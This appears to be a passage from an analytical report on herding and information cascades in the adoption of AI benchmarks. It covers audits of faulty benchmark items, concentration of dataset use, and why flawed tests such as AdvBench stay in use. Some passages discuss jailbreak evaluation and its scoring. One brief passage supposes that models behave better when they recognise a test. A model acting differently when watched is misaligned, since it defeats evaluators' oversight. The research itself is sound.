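Suppose each evaluator can buy one signal that is right 70% of the time. The first buys it and adopts the benchmark. If the second simply copies, it is right 70% of the time. If it buys a signal, the two signals agree 58% of the time, and it then makes the right choice with probability 49/58. The other 42% of the time they cancel out, and either choice has an even chance of being right. Its overall accuracy is

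$$0.58\times\frac{49}{58}+0.42\times\frac12=0.49+0.21=0.70$$

The second evaluator gains nothing from its own signal, so it will copy the first if checking costs anything. The third evaluator knows this and faces the same decision, as does everyone after it. They all then rely on the first evaluator's check and are wrong 30% of the time, almost twice the 15.5% error rate they would have if checks were free.

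Publishing the evidence doesn't solve this problem, because later evaluators have none to publish. Ali's results hold even if everyone can see all the information their predecessors acquired.

A more thorough check might still be worth buying. Suppose the second evaluator can buy another signal if its first one contradicts the earlier choice. Its accuracy then rises from 70% to 78.4%, and it buys 1.42 signals on average. The check is worth buying if each signal costs less than about 6% of the value of the right choice. A quick look at the benchmark may therefore be worthwhile only if the evaluator is willing to look again.

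When checks are costly, seeing someone else's choice can even leave people worse informed than seeing none. Bikhchandani and colleagues show how this can happen when people sometimes misread others' choices. If the second evaluator misreads the first one's choice 5% of the time, perhaps because a test has changed but kept its name, copying is right only 68% of the time. Checking would raise this to 70%, but the evaluator won't check if that costs more than the extra two points are worth. If it had seen nobody else's choice, it would have been willing to pay ten times as much for the check.

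This premise applies most to people who rely on published scores without running the test. It applies less to evaluators who run the test themselves, because they have the model's answers and can read a few dozen in little time.

### Choices between yes and no

Evaluators who could say exactly how much they trusted a test would reveal their evidence to everyone else. Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, worked out when choices on a graded scale lead a group to the truth. Suppose each evaluator gives the barking-dog benchmark a weight *a* between 0 and 1 and loses (*a* − *θ*)², where *θ* is 1 if the benchmark is the better test and 0 if it is the worse one. Each evaluator minimizes their expected loss by setting *a* to the probability they assign to the benchmark being better.

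If the first two evaluators have favourable signals and the third has an unfavourable one, they choose weights of 0.70, 0.84 and 0.70. The drop from 0.84 to 0.70 reveals the third evaluator's signal, so the fourth can use it. In the binary model, the third evaluator adopts despite its signal, which stays hidden. When evaluators choose weights instead, no cascade starts, and a long line of them eventually learns which test is better.

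Ali shows that even a small restriction on the range of choices can bring herds back. Suppose evaluators drop the benchmark completely when they think it has less than a 25% chance of being the better test. Once unfavourable signals outnumber favourable ones by three, the next evaluator will drop it whatever its own check shows, so learning stops. At *p* = 0.7, a better benchmark has about an 8% chance of being dropped permanently in this way. A worse benchmark cannot keep a high weight permanently, because evaluators keep adjusting the weight as they learn. But if they wrongly drop the newer benchmark, the older, poorer test stays in full use.

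Adding a middle option can also make things worse. Suppose evaluators may adopt the benchmark, reject it, or report the score with a warning, and the warning is the best choice whenever the benchmark's chance of being better is between 20% and 90%. The first evaluator's own check puts that chance at either 30% or 70%, so it reports the score with a warning either way. Its choice doesn't show what its check found, so later evaluators learn nothing from it and do the same. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention this danger of a compromise option. A standard sentence about a benchmark's "limitations" might have this effect if evaluators attach it to good and bad tests alike.

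In practice, evaluators' choices are partly graded, because they run many tests and can rely on some more than others. For instance, Anthropic kept running SecureBio's DNA-design test but wrote in the card that it doubted the scores showed whether the designs would work. Readers of the card therefore see something close to a graded choice. But evaluators seldom put a number on their trust in a test, so even careful readers may disagree about how much doubt they are expressing.

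### What later events reveal

Unlike people who choose a bad restaurant, evaluators who choose a bad safety test may not find out for years, because the harms that matter most are rare.

Suppose a model that has passed a good test has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and one that has passed a poor test has a 2% chance. Over 100 model-years, models that passed the poor test would cause two incidents on average. Yet observing exactly two incidents would raise the odds that the test is poor by a factor of only about 1.5. An evaluator would need about 430 model-years of evidence, on average, to outweigh two earlier adoptions at *p* = 0.7. These rates are invented, but the same problem affects any test for rare disasters. Companies get faster feedback on common failures such as insulting replies, which they can find in user logs.

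Feedback also comes only from tests that somebody tries. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which everyone sees how every earlier choice turned out, and people still settle on the worse option because nobody tries the other one. For example, an established test might be worth 1 to each evaluator, while a new one has a 60% chance of being worth 2 and a 40% chance of being worth −2. The new test is worth 0.4 on average, which is less than 1, so nobody tries it. The first evaluator to try it would lose 0.6 on average, but each later evaluator would gain 0.6 on average, since they could adopt the new test if it turned out well and ignore it otherwise. The group would therefore benefit from the trial, on average, if there were at least two later evaluators.

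Evaluators do have an advantage over the people in the cascade model, because they can run a neglected test on an old AI model. If an AI model causes harm after passing the barking-dog benchmark, someone with access to it can check whether the older test would have given a warning.

Every evaluator gets feedback from published scores, which reveal saturation much more readily than low validity. Akhtar and colleagues used such scores to identify 29 saturated benchmarks, 14 of which were in the very high group. The saturated share rose from 43% among benchmarks less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant.

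Some features that might have kept a benchmark useful made no clear difference. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four were private. Benchmarks that appeared in more developers' reports were no more saturated than others once the researchers accounted for age. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but partly because the formula gives a larger benchmark a lower saturation index for the same gap in scores.

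Finding quality problems took more work. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems were more saturated than the other 20 and older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9. Akhtar and colleagues could not tell whether models were exploiting the faults, benchmark builders had become more careful, or critics had had longer to examine the older tests. If the last explanation is right, some of the 20 apparently sound benchmarks have faults that nobody has found yet.

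Evaluators may therefore replace a poor test because it is saturated, meaning that all the best models score alike, without learning that it was poor. They could then choose its successor in the same way.

### An AI tool that checks the tests

AI can now do much of the search for faulty benchmark items. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One AI agent collects a benchmark's files. Another reads each task with its reference answer and scoring code, and looks for mismatches between the task's instructions and how it is scored. Both stages of this audit were automatic, and the agent that judged the tasks ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

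The tool rates a fault's severity by whether five hypothetical experienced people who see only the task's instructions could work out what the scoring requires. The fault is minor if they could do so with some effort. It is major if no amount of expertise would be enough, or if the scoring tests something other than what the task requires.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major fault | Tasks with only minor faults |
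|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
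| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Safety and alignment had the worst results. About half of the faults there were in scoring, which Wang and colleagues attribute to complicated grading methods, including unreliable AI graders. In mathematics, where a program can check a numerical answer, most faults were in the instructions.

The 42.2% is a poor guide to a typical safety test because a few benchmarks raise it a great deal. The tool found major faults in 197 of the 200 tasks it examined from BenchmarkCards, a collection of documentation about benchmarks rather than a safety test. In the median safety benchmark, about 27% of tasks had a major fault, and the number ranged from 6 of 200 tasks in SAGE-Eval to 176 of 200 in SeCodePLT. The audit also left out AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three well-known sets of harmful requests.

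Wang and colleagues compared the tool's findings with a list of faults that other people had found, and asked reviewers to examine samples of the findings. The table uses their stricter standard, under which a finding counts only if it identifies the same underlying fault as an entry on the list or if a reviewer fully agrees with it.

| What the tool was checked against | Known faults it found | Its findings that were confirmed |
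|---|---|---|
| Repairs by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 | 14 of 21 | 58% |
| An expert list for BixBench | 15 of 24 | 50% |
| An expert list for ScienceAgentBench | 10 of 12 | 41% |
| Review of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks | – | 73% |
| Review of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified | – | 92% |

The figures in the first three rows understate the tool's accuracy, because real faults missing from the list count against the tool. Reviewers examined 11 findings on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers had not repaired, and fully agreed with eight. The tool also flagged both tasks that OpenAI gave as examples when it explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers at least partly agreed with 91% of the 56 major findings.

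None of the 12 benchmarks in that review was a safety benchmark. The tool's precision may be lower on safety benchmarks, where even experts can disagree about the right answer.

The tool finds more faults when it can also read records of AI agents attempting the tasks, as it did for the 25 findings in the last row. On average, only 53% of the tasks it marked as having a major fault when it had the records got the same mark when it didn't. Removing the tasks it flagged using the records raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places, but some lower-ranked systems moved eight places.

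An audit without such records cost about $0.60 a task, or $240 for 400 requests, the length of the barking-dog benchmark. If the tool finds two-thirds of the faulty requests and wrongly flags 7% of the sound ones, roughly what the checks above suggest, it would flag about 40 of the 400 requests when 5% are faulty and about 88 when 25% are. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the audit would be much stronger evidence than two adoptions.

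Most evaluators could afford to audit both the benchmark and the older test, which would cost about $480. If the comparison picked the better test 95% of the time, an evaluator in a cascade would raise its accuracy from 84.5% to 95%. The audit would then be worth its cost to any such evaluator that valued the right choice at more than about $4,600. Wang and colleagues have also released their findings, which evaluators can consult for free.

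Audits that take little effort therefore undermine the premise when the flaw is in a test's items or scoring. If an evaluator can get this evidence and still follows earlier choices, a cascade is a poor explanation unless the evaluator doesn't know about the audit or doubts its result.

The premise is more plausible for validity. The tool would probably detect that a worried puppy owner's question was mislabeled as harmful, but it isn't designed to check whether declining 400 blunt requests shows that a model is unwilling to help with cruelty. A benchmark with clear instructions and consistent scoring could therefore get a clean report even if it measures the wrong thing.

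### When every check misses the same flaw

The 176 faulty tasks in SeCodePLT may not be independent findings. If the tasks share scoring code, one fault in that code could affect all of them, and one error in how the tool interprets it could cause all of them to be flagged wrongly. Evaluators who run the same tool on the same benchmark would share that error, much like laboratories that rely on the same paper.

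Wang and colleagues made an assumption about independence themselves when they looked for widely used benchmarks. They took those in at least two of five developers' release reports, on the view that several developers had "independently chose[n]" them. This was a reasonable way to pick benchmarks for an audit, but the developers may have read one another's earlier reports. If so, a benchmark's second appearance is weaker evidence of its quality than its first.

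Shared evidence makes earlier choices easier to overturn, provided that later evaluators know it was shared. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first two evaluators relied on the same source and so received the same signal. Their adoptions then favour the benchmark by odds of about 3 to 1 instead of 5.4 to 1. To go against them, a third evaluator with a separate source needs a check that is right about 75% of the time, instead of 84.5%. If it wrongly assumes that the first two worked independently, it will follow them when it shouldn't.

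Naive herding happens when people overestimate how independent earlier choices were, but underestimating this also does harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Bohren in which some people copy others and some use only their own evidence, but nobody can tell which is which. If people greatly underestimate how many decide independently, they never settle on a choice, because a few dissenters can change everyone's mind.

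Shared blind spots are worse than cascades in one respect, because publishing more evidence doesn't correct them. Suppose a fifth of poor tests have a flaw that no evaluator's method can detect, so every check of those tests is favourable. Pooling 21 checks would then miss at least 20% of poor tests, though it would be wrong only 2.6% of the time if the checks' errors were independent.

Evaluators share several things that could cause this. If the barking-dog requests leaked into the data that developers use to train their models, every evaluator would see scores that were too good, and reading the requests would not reveal why. If all evaluators use the same AI grader, and it passes replies that decline a request but then hint at the answer, every evaluator will overestimate how safe a model is.

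The models themselves could be another source of error shared by evaluators. Advanced models can often tell a test from ordinary use, though they do not necessarily behave differently as a result. If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, every evaluator who uses a recognisable test will get the same reassuring result, however carefully they have checked its items.

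## How concentrated the use of tests is, and what predicts it

AI developers report many of the same ability tests but few of the same safety tests. Among researchers, though, some safety benchmarks get far more citations than others, especially those with prominent authors. These patterns don't explain why evaluators chose the tests they did, but they help identify where a poor test could become locked in, since a test that hardly anyone else uses has no coordination benefit to keep people using it.

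### Datasets in machine learning, 2015 to 2020

Machine-learning researchers were crowding onto a few datasets well before most of today's safety benchmarks existed. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 26,691 papers in 133 areas of research, such as face recognition and image generation. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists normally use to measure inequality of income:

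$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n(n-1)\bar x}$$

Here *n* is the number of datasets, *x*ᵢ is how often papers used dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average use per dataset. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, if papers use five datasets 68, 8, 8, 8 and 8 times, the coefficient is 0.6.

That was also the median across research areas in 2020. For comparison, the Gini coefficient for income is about 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa, the most unequal country. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient for dataset use had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of each area. The trend was weaker in language research, the area closest to today's safety testing, and whether the coefficient rose or fell there depended on the statistical model. Across all areas, datasets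 introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Researchers had alternatives. In the median area, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been created specifically for that area, yet 57.8% of the time researchers used one created for another area. Only about 7% of papers on image generation used a dataset developed for image generation.

Some concentration is healthy. Koch and colleagues point out that many people have to use a benchmark before anyone can establish whether it is valid, and that some datasets are too expensive for most institutions to make. But wide use didn't guarantee that a dataset was sound. Two of the eight most used face recognition datasets had since been retracted by their creators, one over serious ethical violations.

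The choice of tests can also decide which model looks best. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) averaged the scores of more than 55 models over different combinations of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, then a leading language benchmark. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks. Across those 70 combinations, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

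Dehghani and colleagues compare benchmarks to social media posts that go viral, because early citations probably influence later adoption. They also observe that a single influential paper can make a neglected test popular. They didn't measure either effect.

### Whose benchmarks attract attention

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, measured which institutions produce the most influential benchmarks for language models. They gave each benchmark an "authority" score based on its citations, *c*, and its stars, *s*, which are the bookmarks it has received on the code-sharing site GitHub:

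$$a=\log(1+c)+0.25\log(1+s)$$

They then divided each score equally among the institutions where the benchmark's authors worked. They report a Gini coefficient of 0.89 across 424 institutions. The leading institution had 31% of the total score and the top three had about 49%, while more than 300 institutions had less than 0.1% each. Model-building was less concentrated: the most prolific developer built about 17% of the models in their data.

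This coefficient describes who writes benchmarks, and authorship can be much more concentrated than the use of tests. If a company had helped write 50 benchmarks and evaluators used them all equally, the company would have a large share of the authority even though no single benchmark dominated.

The figure of 0.89 is also hard to reconcile with others in the same paper. When Cebrian and colleagues checked whether the age of benchmarks affected their results, they started from a coefficient of 0.675, which their adjustments lowered to between 0.58 and 0.65. They also report a Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of the squares of all the institutions' shares) of 0.042, but one institution with a 31% share would alone add 0.096 to the index. Influence is clearly unequal, but the exact degree is uncertain. Cebrian and colleagues found no clear evidence that influence was becoming more or less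 concentrated.

To explore what might reduce concentration, they simulated a line of evaluators who either publish a new benchmark or choose an existing one. The probability of choosing benchmark *i* is proportional to

$$A_i^{1.5}\,e^{-\beta O_i}$$

where *A*ᵢ counts its past uses and *O*ᵢ measures how overused it has become. Without the penalty for overuse, *β*, evaluators would be 1,000 times as likely to choose a benchmark with 100 past uses as one with a single use. If nobody published new benchmarks, one benchmark took over however large the penalty was. If even one evaluator in 10,000 published a new one, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index fell below 0.2, and changing the penalty made little difference.

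New benchmarks probably reduce concentration, but that threshold is doubtful. At that rate, only one new benchmark would be expected in each 10,000-step simulation. Even if it took half the users from a dominant benchmark, the index would fall only to 0.5. In the history Koch and colleagues describe, concentration rose even though researchers kept creating datasets. Since no benchmark in the simulation is better than another, the simulation also can't show whether new ones help evaluators choose well.

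### Thirty-one safety benchmarks

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) investigated which safety benchmarks researchers adopt. It compared 31 benchmark papers released between November 2022 and November 2024 with 382 other papers on the same three subjects: jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards; hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods; and prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text that misleads a model about what it should do.

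Nobody keeps a central record of who runs which benchmark, so Chu and colleagues measured adoption mainly by citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. They also counted GitHub stars, but stars per day correlated at only 0.47 with citations per day, so at least one of these measures tracks use only loosely. Citation counts can include papers that didn't run the benchmark and miss companies that ran it without citing it.

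Citations per day had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the h-index of the benchmark's most prominent author. A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the benchmarks by h-index and by citations per day gave the same list. The relationship is strong, but with only 31 benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.47 to 0.85. A benchmark's own success can hardly explain the correlation, since one paper can raise an author's h-index by at most one.

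Chu and colleagues found that citations had no statistically significant link to whether a company took part, where the authors worked, or whether the paper had been formally published.

They also tested whether the benchmarks' code worked. Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run it, with a limit of four hours for set-up and repairs. Counting the better attempt for each benchmark, 12 ran as published, nine ran after changes, three never ran, and seven had no code to run. Benchmarks with working code had significantly more citations than those without accessible code (*p* = 0.004). The comparison between code that ran and code that failed was inconclusive, which is unsurprising with only three failures.

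Well-written code did not appear to attract more citations. Chu and colleagues measured code quality and maintenance in several ways, including with Pylint, a program that scans code for errors and poor style. No measure correlated significantly with adoption. They conclude that researchers care whether code works, not how well it is written. But with only 27 code repositories, a correlation had to exceed about 0.38 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons, so they could have missed a moderate link.

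Code quality is different from validity. Flawless code could send the 400 barking-dog requests to a model and count the refusals even if the requests were badly chosen or labelled, and an excellent set of questions might come with untidy code. Chu and colleagues did not measure validity, so the lack of a link with code quality doesn't show that researchers ignore validity.

Code that needs repairs can still make a shared test less useful. The two doctoral researchers sometimes repaired the same benchmark in different ways, one by rewriting its calls to an OpenAI software library and the other by changing the library or adding code around it. If laboratories do the same, their published scores on the same benchmark may not be strictly comparable.

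### What an author's reputation can do

The correlation with h-index is what we would expect if evaluators used an author's reputation to judge a test. It is reasonable to trust a test more if its author has done good work before, especially when the test is hard to check.

Reputation can make all evaluators ignore their own checks even before anyone has made a choice. Suppose evaluators think that a test from a famous team has a 75% chance of being better than the alternative, or odds of 3 to 1. If each evaluator's check is right 70% of the time, an unfavourable check lowers the odds only to 9 to 7, which still favours the test. The first evaluator adopts it whatever the check shows, and so does everyone after. If the 75% estimate is accurate, they are all wrong 25% of the time. This is a herd but not an information cascade, because the evaluators are relying on the team's reputation rather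 than on one another's choices.

A weaker reputation would work like the slight initial preference in Banerjee's restaurant example. If evaluators gave the famous team's test a 60% chance of being better, one adoption would start a cascade in its favour, but a cascade against it would take two rejections.

The correlation doesn't show that any of this happened. Prominent researchers may build better benchmarks, or have more colleagues who hear about their work. Researchers may also cite famous people more often on any subject, which would raise a benchmark's citations without affecting which tests anyone runs. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate an author's prominence from a benchmark's quality.

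Researchers could narrow this down by checking whether h-index predicts citations equally well for the 382 papers that aren't benchmarks. If it does, the correlation may only reflect how researchers cite papers in general. Better still, they could compare benchmarks that someone had rated for validity without knowing who wrote them. If famous authors' benchmarks were no more valid but evaluators still used them more, that would be much stronger evidence that reputation affects choices.

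Chu and colleagues also surveyed 42 people with experience in language-model safety, who broadly agreed that a benchmark's authors, institutions and location are associated with its adoption. This is weak evidence about causes, because people who thought famous authors wrote better benchmarks could have given the same answer.

### Popularity as a reason to choose a test

Some researchers explicitly treat other people's choices as evidence. Wang and colleagues, for example, picked benchmarks to audit from those that at least two of five developers had reported. Using the same rule to decide which tests to trust would be riskier.

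A more detailed example comes from InfiX AI's *InfiX-V1* (2026), a November report on a new language model. The developers began with 44 possible tests of ability and counted how many of 24 other model reports used each one. Popularity was their main criterion, because they could compare a score with published results only if others had reported the same test. But they also measured how noisy each test was, how well it distinguished between models, and how much it overlapped with other tests, so they left out some popular ones.

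They then compared their 23 chosen tests with two alternatives of the same size, one picked at random and one picked only by popularity.

| Average for the chosen tests | InfiX AI's choice | Random choice | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that used each test, out of 24 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| Pairs of models that a test clearly separated | 74.6% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Reliability, from comparing halves of a test | 0.883 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
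| Overlap with other tests (lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.376 | 0.409 |

Among the 44 candidates, the most popular tests were barely better than randomly chosen ones at separating models or giving reliable scores, and they overlapped more. Popularity was therefore almost useless as evidence of those two qualities. The comparison doesn't cover validity, and someone may have filtered out worse tests before the candidates were listed.

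InfiX AI kept four tests that had failed its quality standard, because leaving them out would have made its results impossible to compare with other people's. The developers knew about the weakness and stated their reason, so this is good evidence of a coordination benefit rather than a cascade. They warned readers not to make too much of small differences on those four tests. They also replaced three popular tests, including MMLU, with cleaner versions, so comparability didn't prevent them from switching when the replacement was close enough to the original.

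One of the four weak tests was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Wang and colleagues' tool found major faults in only five of them, so a test can fail a standard for reliable measurement even when most of its questions are sound. An evaluator who knew only that GPQA-Diamond was popular would not know either result.

### Many safety tests, few shared ones

Safety testing looks much less concentrated than capability testing. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and concluded that the field's main problem is fragmentation. Only seven reached the catalogue's "Popular" tier, partly because the tier is limited by definition to benchmarks that are recognised community standards or have many citations.

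Benchmarks that use the same name for a score may not measure the same thing. Three benchmarks in the catalogue report a "safety score", but one measures whether a model leaks forbidden information, another averages how safely it responds to users with different needs, and the third weights answers about medical safety. Solanke also classified 137 of the benchmarks' code repositories as stale, so many evaluators who want to use an existing safety test may find that nobody is maintaining it.

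Even when many tests exist, their use can still be concentrated if most people choose from the same short list. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that safety datasets have become increasingly fragmented, yet researchers still base comparisons on a few commonly used sets, typically of only 100 to 500 harmful prompts.

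Developers seem to have been slow to adopt newer public tests. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found that the most popular ones in publications about new models dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two-thirds of the datasets it covered came from 2023 or later. This could be early lock-in, or developers may have needed time to find and check the new datasets. The review also found that developers differed widely in which datasets they used, and that commercial developers often relied on private data.

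Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the benchmarks that developers reported for seven leading models from 2025. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible results on nine tests of ability, but only five on nine tests of safety and responsible AI.

| Model | Ability tests reported, out of 9 | Safety and responsible-AI tests reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
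| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Stanford HAI cautions that developers also test safety internally but rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks. The table may miss some convergence because it covers only nine safety tests, most of them from 2024. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which aren't in the table.

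### Whether there is enough convergence for lock-in

Lock-in is not yet the main worry for the safety tests that developers publish. In the AI Index, at most two of the seven developers reported any one of the nine safety tests. There are only five entries in total. GPT-5.2's developer reported only StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported, and the other four entries come from two developers.

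When so few developers use the same test, the benefit of coordinating is weak. In the earlier example, an evaluator gained 0.6 from the older, worse test, 1 from a newer one, and up to 0.5 more from using the same test as everyone else. If only one of the other six developers uses the old test, keeping it is worth about 0.68, compared with 1 for switching alone. A developer who knows about the better test should therefore switch even if nobody else does. One that keeps the old test may have another reason to prefer it, such as a flattering score, or may not know that the newer one is better.

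The case for lock-in is stronger in academic research on harmful prompts. A researcher who invents a new jailbreak needs to compare it with older ones, so it helps to use the same requests as earlier papers. The thousands of citations of AdvBench are consistent with lock-in, but also with a cascade or a belief that the set is good enough. A poor test could persist among these researchers even if large laboratories rely on private tests.

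Fragmentation has a drawback too, because evaluators who use different tests can't pool what they learn. Suppose they can run 180 checks in total, each right 70% of the time. If they check 180 benchmarks once each, they will misjudge about 30% of them. If they concentrate on 20 benchmarks and publish nine independent checks of each, a majority vote will misjudge only about 10%. Concentrated use therefore helps if evaluators publish their checks, but much less if they only copy one another's choices.

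The use of tests has not yet converged, but new rules could change that quickly. If auditors working under the Illinois law look to one another for best practices, the first few could determine which tests the rest use, much as an early lead can determine which technology wins in Arthur's model.

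## What happened to three tests after their flaws were published

Evaluators kept using AdvBench, SWE-bench Verified and MMLU after serious flaws in them had been published. In a pure cascade, good published evidence against a test should lead many evaluators to rely on their own judgement again. If the evaluators knew about the flaws and had a better test available, their continued use of these tests therefore suggests another cause.

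Of the three tests, only AdvBench is a safety test. SWE-bench Verified measures coding and MMLU measures general knowledge, but developers have regularly published scores on both, so it is easier to see who stopped using them and when.

| Test | First use | Published flaws | Alternative | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 520 harmful requests | 2023 | Repetitive items and weak scoring, from 2024 | StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, 2024 | Researchers still run it, often beside newer tests |
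| SWE-bench Verified, 500 coding tasks | 2024 | Faulty tasks and leaked answers, February 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended until July 2026 | OpenAI has stopped reporting it, but Anthropic still did in July |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 2020 | Wrong answers and unclear questions, June 2024 | A corrected subset, and harder tests | Leading developers have dropped the original, but some smaller ones report it |

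### AdvBench

An AI model without safety training wrote AdvBench's requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) started with 50 handwritten examples, then repeatedly showed the model five of them, picked at random, and asked for ten more.

Critics have complained that AdvBench is repetitive, which is likely when a model keeps imitating the same 50 examples. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* describes AdvBench's prompts as simple and highly repetitive in structure. Some are also ambiguous, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in certain places, which a developer might reasonably allow its model to answer.

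Repeated requests make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the 400 barking-dog requests were really 80 requests, each worded in five ways that models treat alike. The margin of error on a score of 50% would be about 11 percentage points, but anyone who treated all 400 requests as separate would calculate it as 5.

AdvBench's scoring was a bigger problem. An attack succeeds if the model makes any attempt to comply, and many researchers have checked this by searching replies for phrases that signal a refusal. On the barking-dog benchmark, such a search might count "I'm sorry about the noise" as a refusal even if the reply went on to name a product. It would also count a reply as harmful if the model agreed to help and then wrote nonsense.

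Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that, compared with human judgement, existing scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so its answers may be useless. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, uses requests for specific information and grades answers by how useful they would be to someone who wanted to do harm.

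*JailbreakBench*, also from 2024, addresses a different complaint. Researchers were calculating success rates in ways that weren't comparable, and many withheld what others needed to reproduce their results. The benchmark offers 100 harmful behaviours, some taken from earlier work, with a fixed set-up and scoring.

Problems with scoring remained after these new tests appeared. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and found that the studies' scoring lacked criteria for individual cases, which led to misleading conclusions. When they gave graders guidelines for each question, the variance between graders fell by at least 76%.

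All three groups were introducing a replacement, so they had a reason to stress the flaws in existing tests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* makes many of the same criticisms without promoting a rival dataset.

#### Who still runs it

Citations are a poor guide to how many people use AdvBench. The paper that introduced it has more than 2,600, but some are for a method of attacking models that the paper also introduced, and others come from papers that criticise AdvBench. The citations also don't show that a referee approved the paper, which Solanke notes is still a preprint.

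The methods sections of later papers are better evidence. In February 2025, *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) used all 520 AdvBench requests alongside two other sets. That June, *SafeTuneBed* (2025) introduced a toolkit that scores replies to AdvBench with both an AI grader, which rates how harmful each reply is, and a list of refusal keywords, the kind of crude check that StrongREJECT was meant to replace. In August 2026, *ALTSTEER* (2026) used four sets of harmful requests, including AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

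Other researchers had moved on to other tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) chose SORRY-Bench as one of the most recent and comprehensive benchmarks, and OpenAI reported StrongREJECT results for GPT-5.2. A handful of papers can show that use of the flawed tests continued, but not whether it was rising or falling. Measuring the trend would require counting the new jailbreak papers that run AdvBench each year.

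Some users may not know about the criticisms. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) used AdvBench for its "standardized and diverse distribution", although critics had been calling it repetitive for two years. *SafeTuneBed* describes AdvBench's prompts as ranging from benign to highly harmful, but the set was built entirely from harmful requests. The researchers either disagreed with the critics or hadn't looked closely at the items.

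#### Why they might still run it

The most obvious reason to keep using AdvBench is to get scores that can be compared with other work. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, even well-funded laboratories with large private datasets still use public ones so that they can compare their results with academic work. A researcher who uses three newer sets can also run AdvBench for this comparison with little extra work.

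But the scores are less comparable than they look. Researchers often run only part of a dataset, and some published jailbreak evaluations have used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, often without properly explaining how they were chosen. In the same paper, the success rate of one attack on one model varied from 71% to 85% across several reasonable set-ups. Solanke found that benchmarks also define "attack success rate" differently. Some count every success, while others ignore repeated strategies or grade how severe the harm is. Researchers who stay with AdvBench for comparability may therefore be giving up accuracy for a benefit they mostly don't get.

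A pure cascade explains this record poorly. Suppose the use of AdvBench had rested on two informative adoptions, and each of the four critical papers was an independent check as reliable as a private signal. Unfavourable signals would then outnumber favourable ones by two, so even an evaluator whose own check was favourable should choose another test. The four papers aren't fully independent, because the 2025 paper cites Souly and colleagues on the repetitive prompts. But in the binary model, one reliable check is enough to make evaluators' choices depend on their own evidence again.

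A naive herd would be harder to stop, because someone who counted hundreds of earlier papers as separate endorsements would hardly be moved by four critics. The researchers who praised AdvBench's diversity may have reasoned this way, or they may have trusted its description.

Reputational herding is also possible. A researcher might include AdvBench so that referees don't ask why it is missing, even if neither the researcher nor the referees think highly of it. When researchers run old and new tests together, herding explains the choice as well as a wish for comparable scores does, and they seldom give their reasons.

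### SWE-bench Verified

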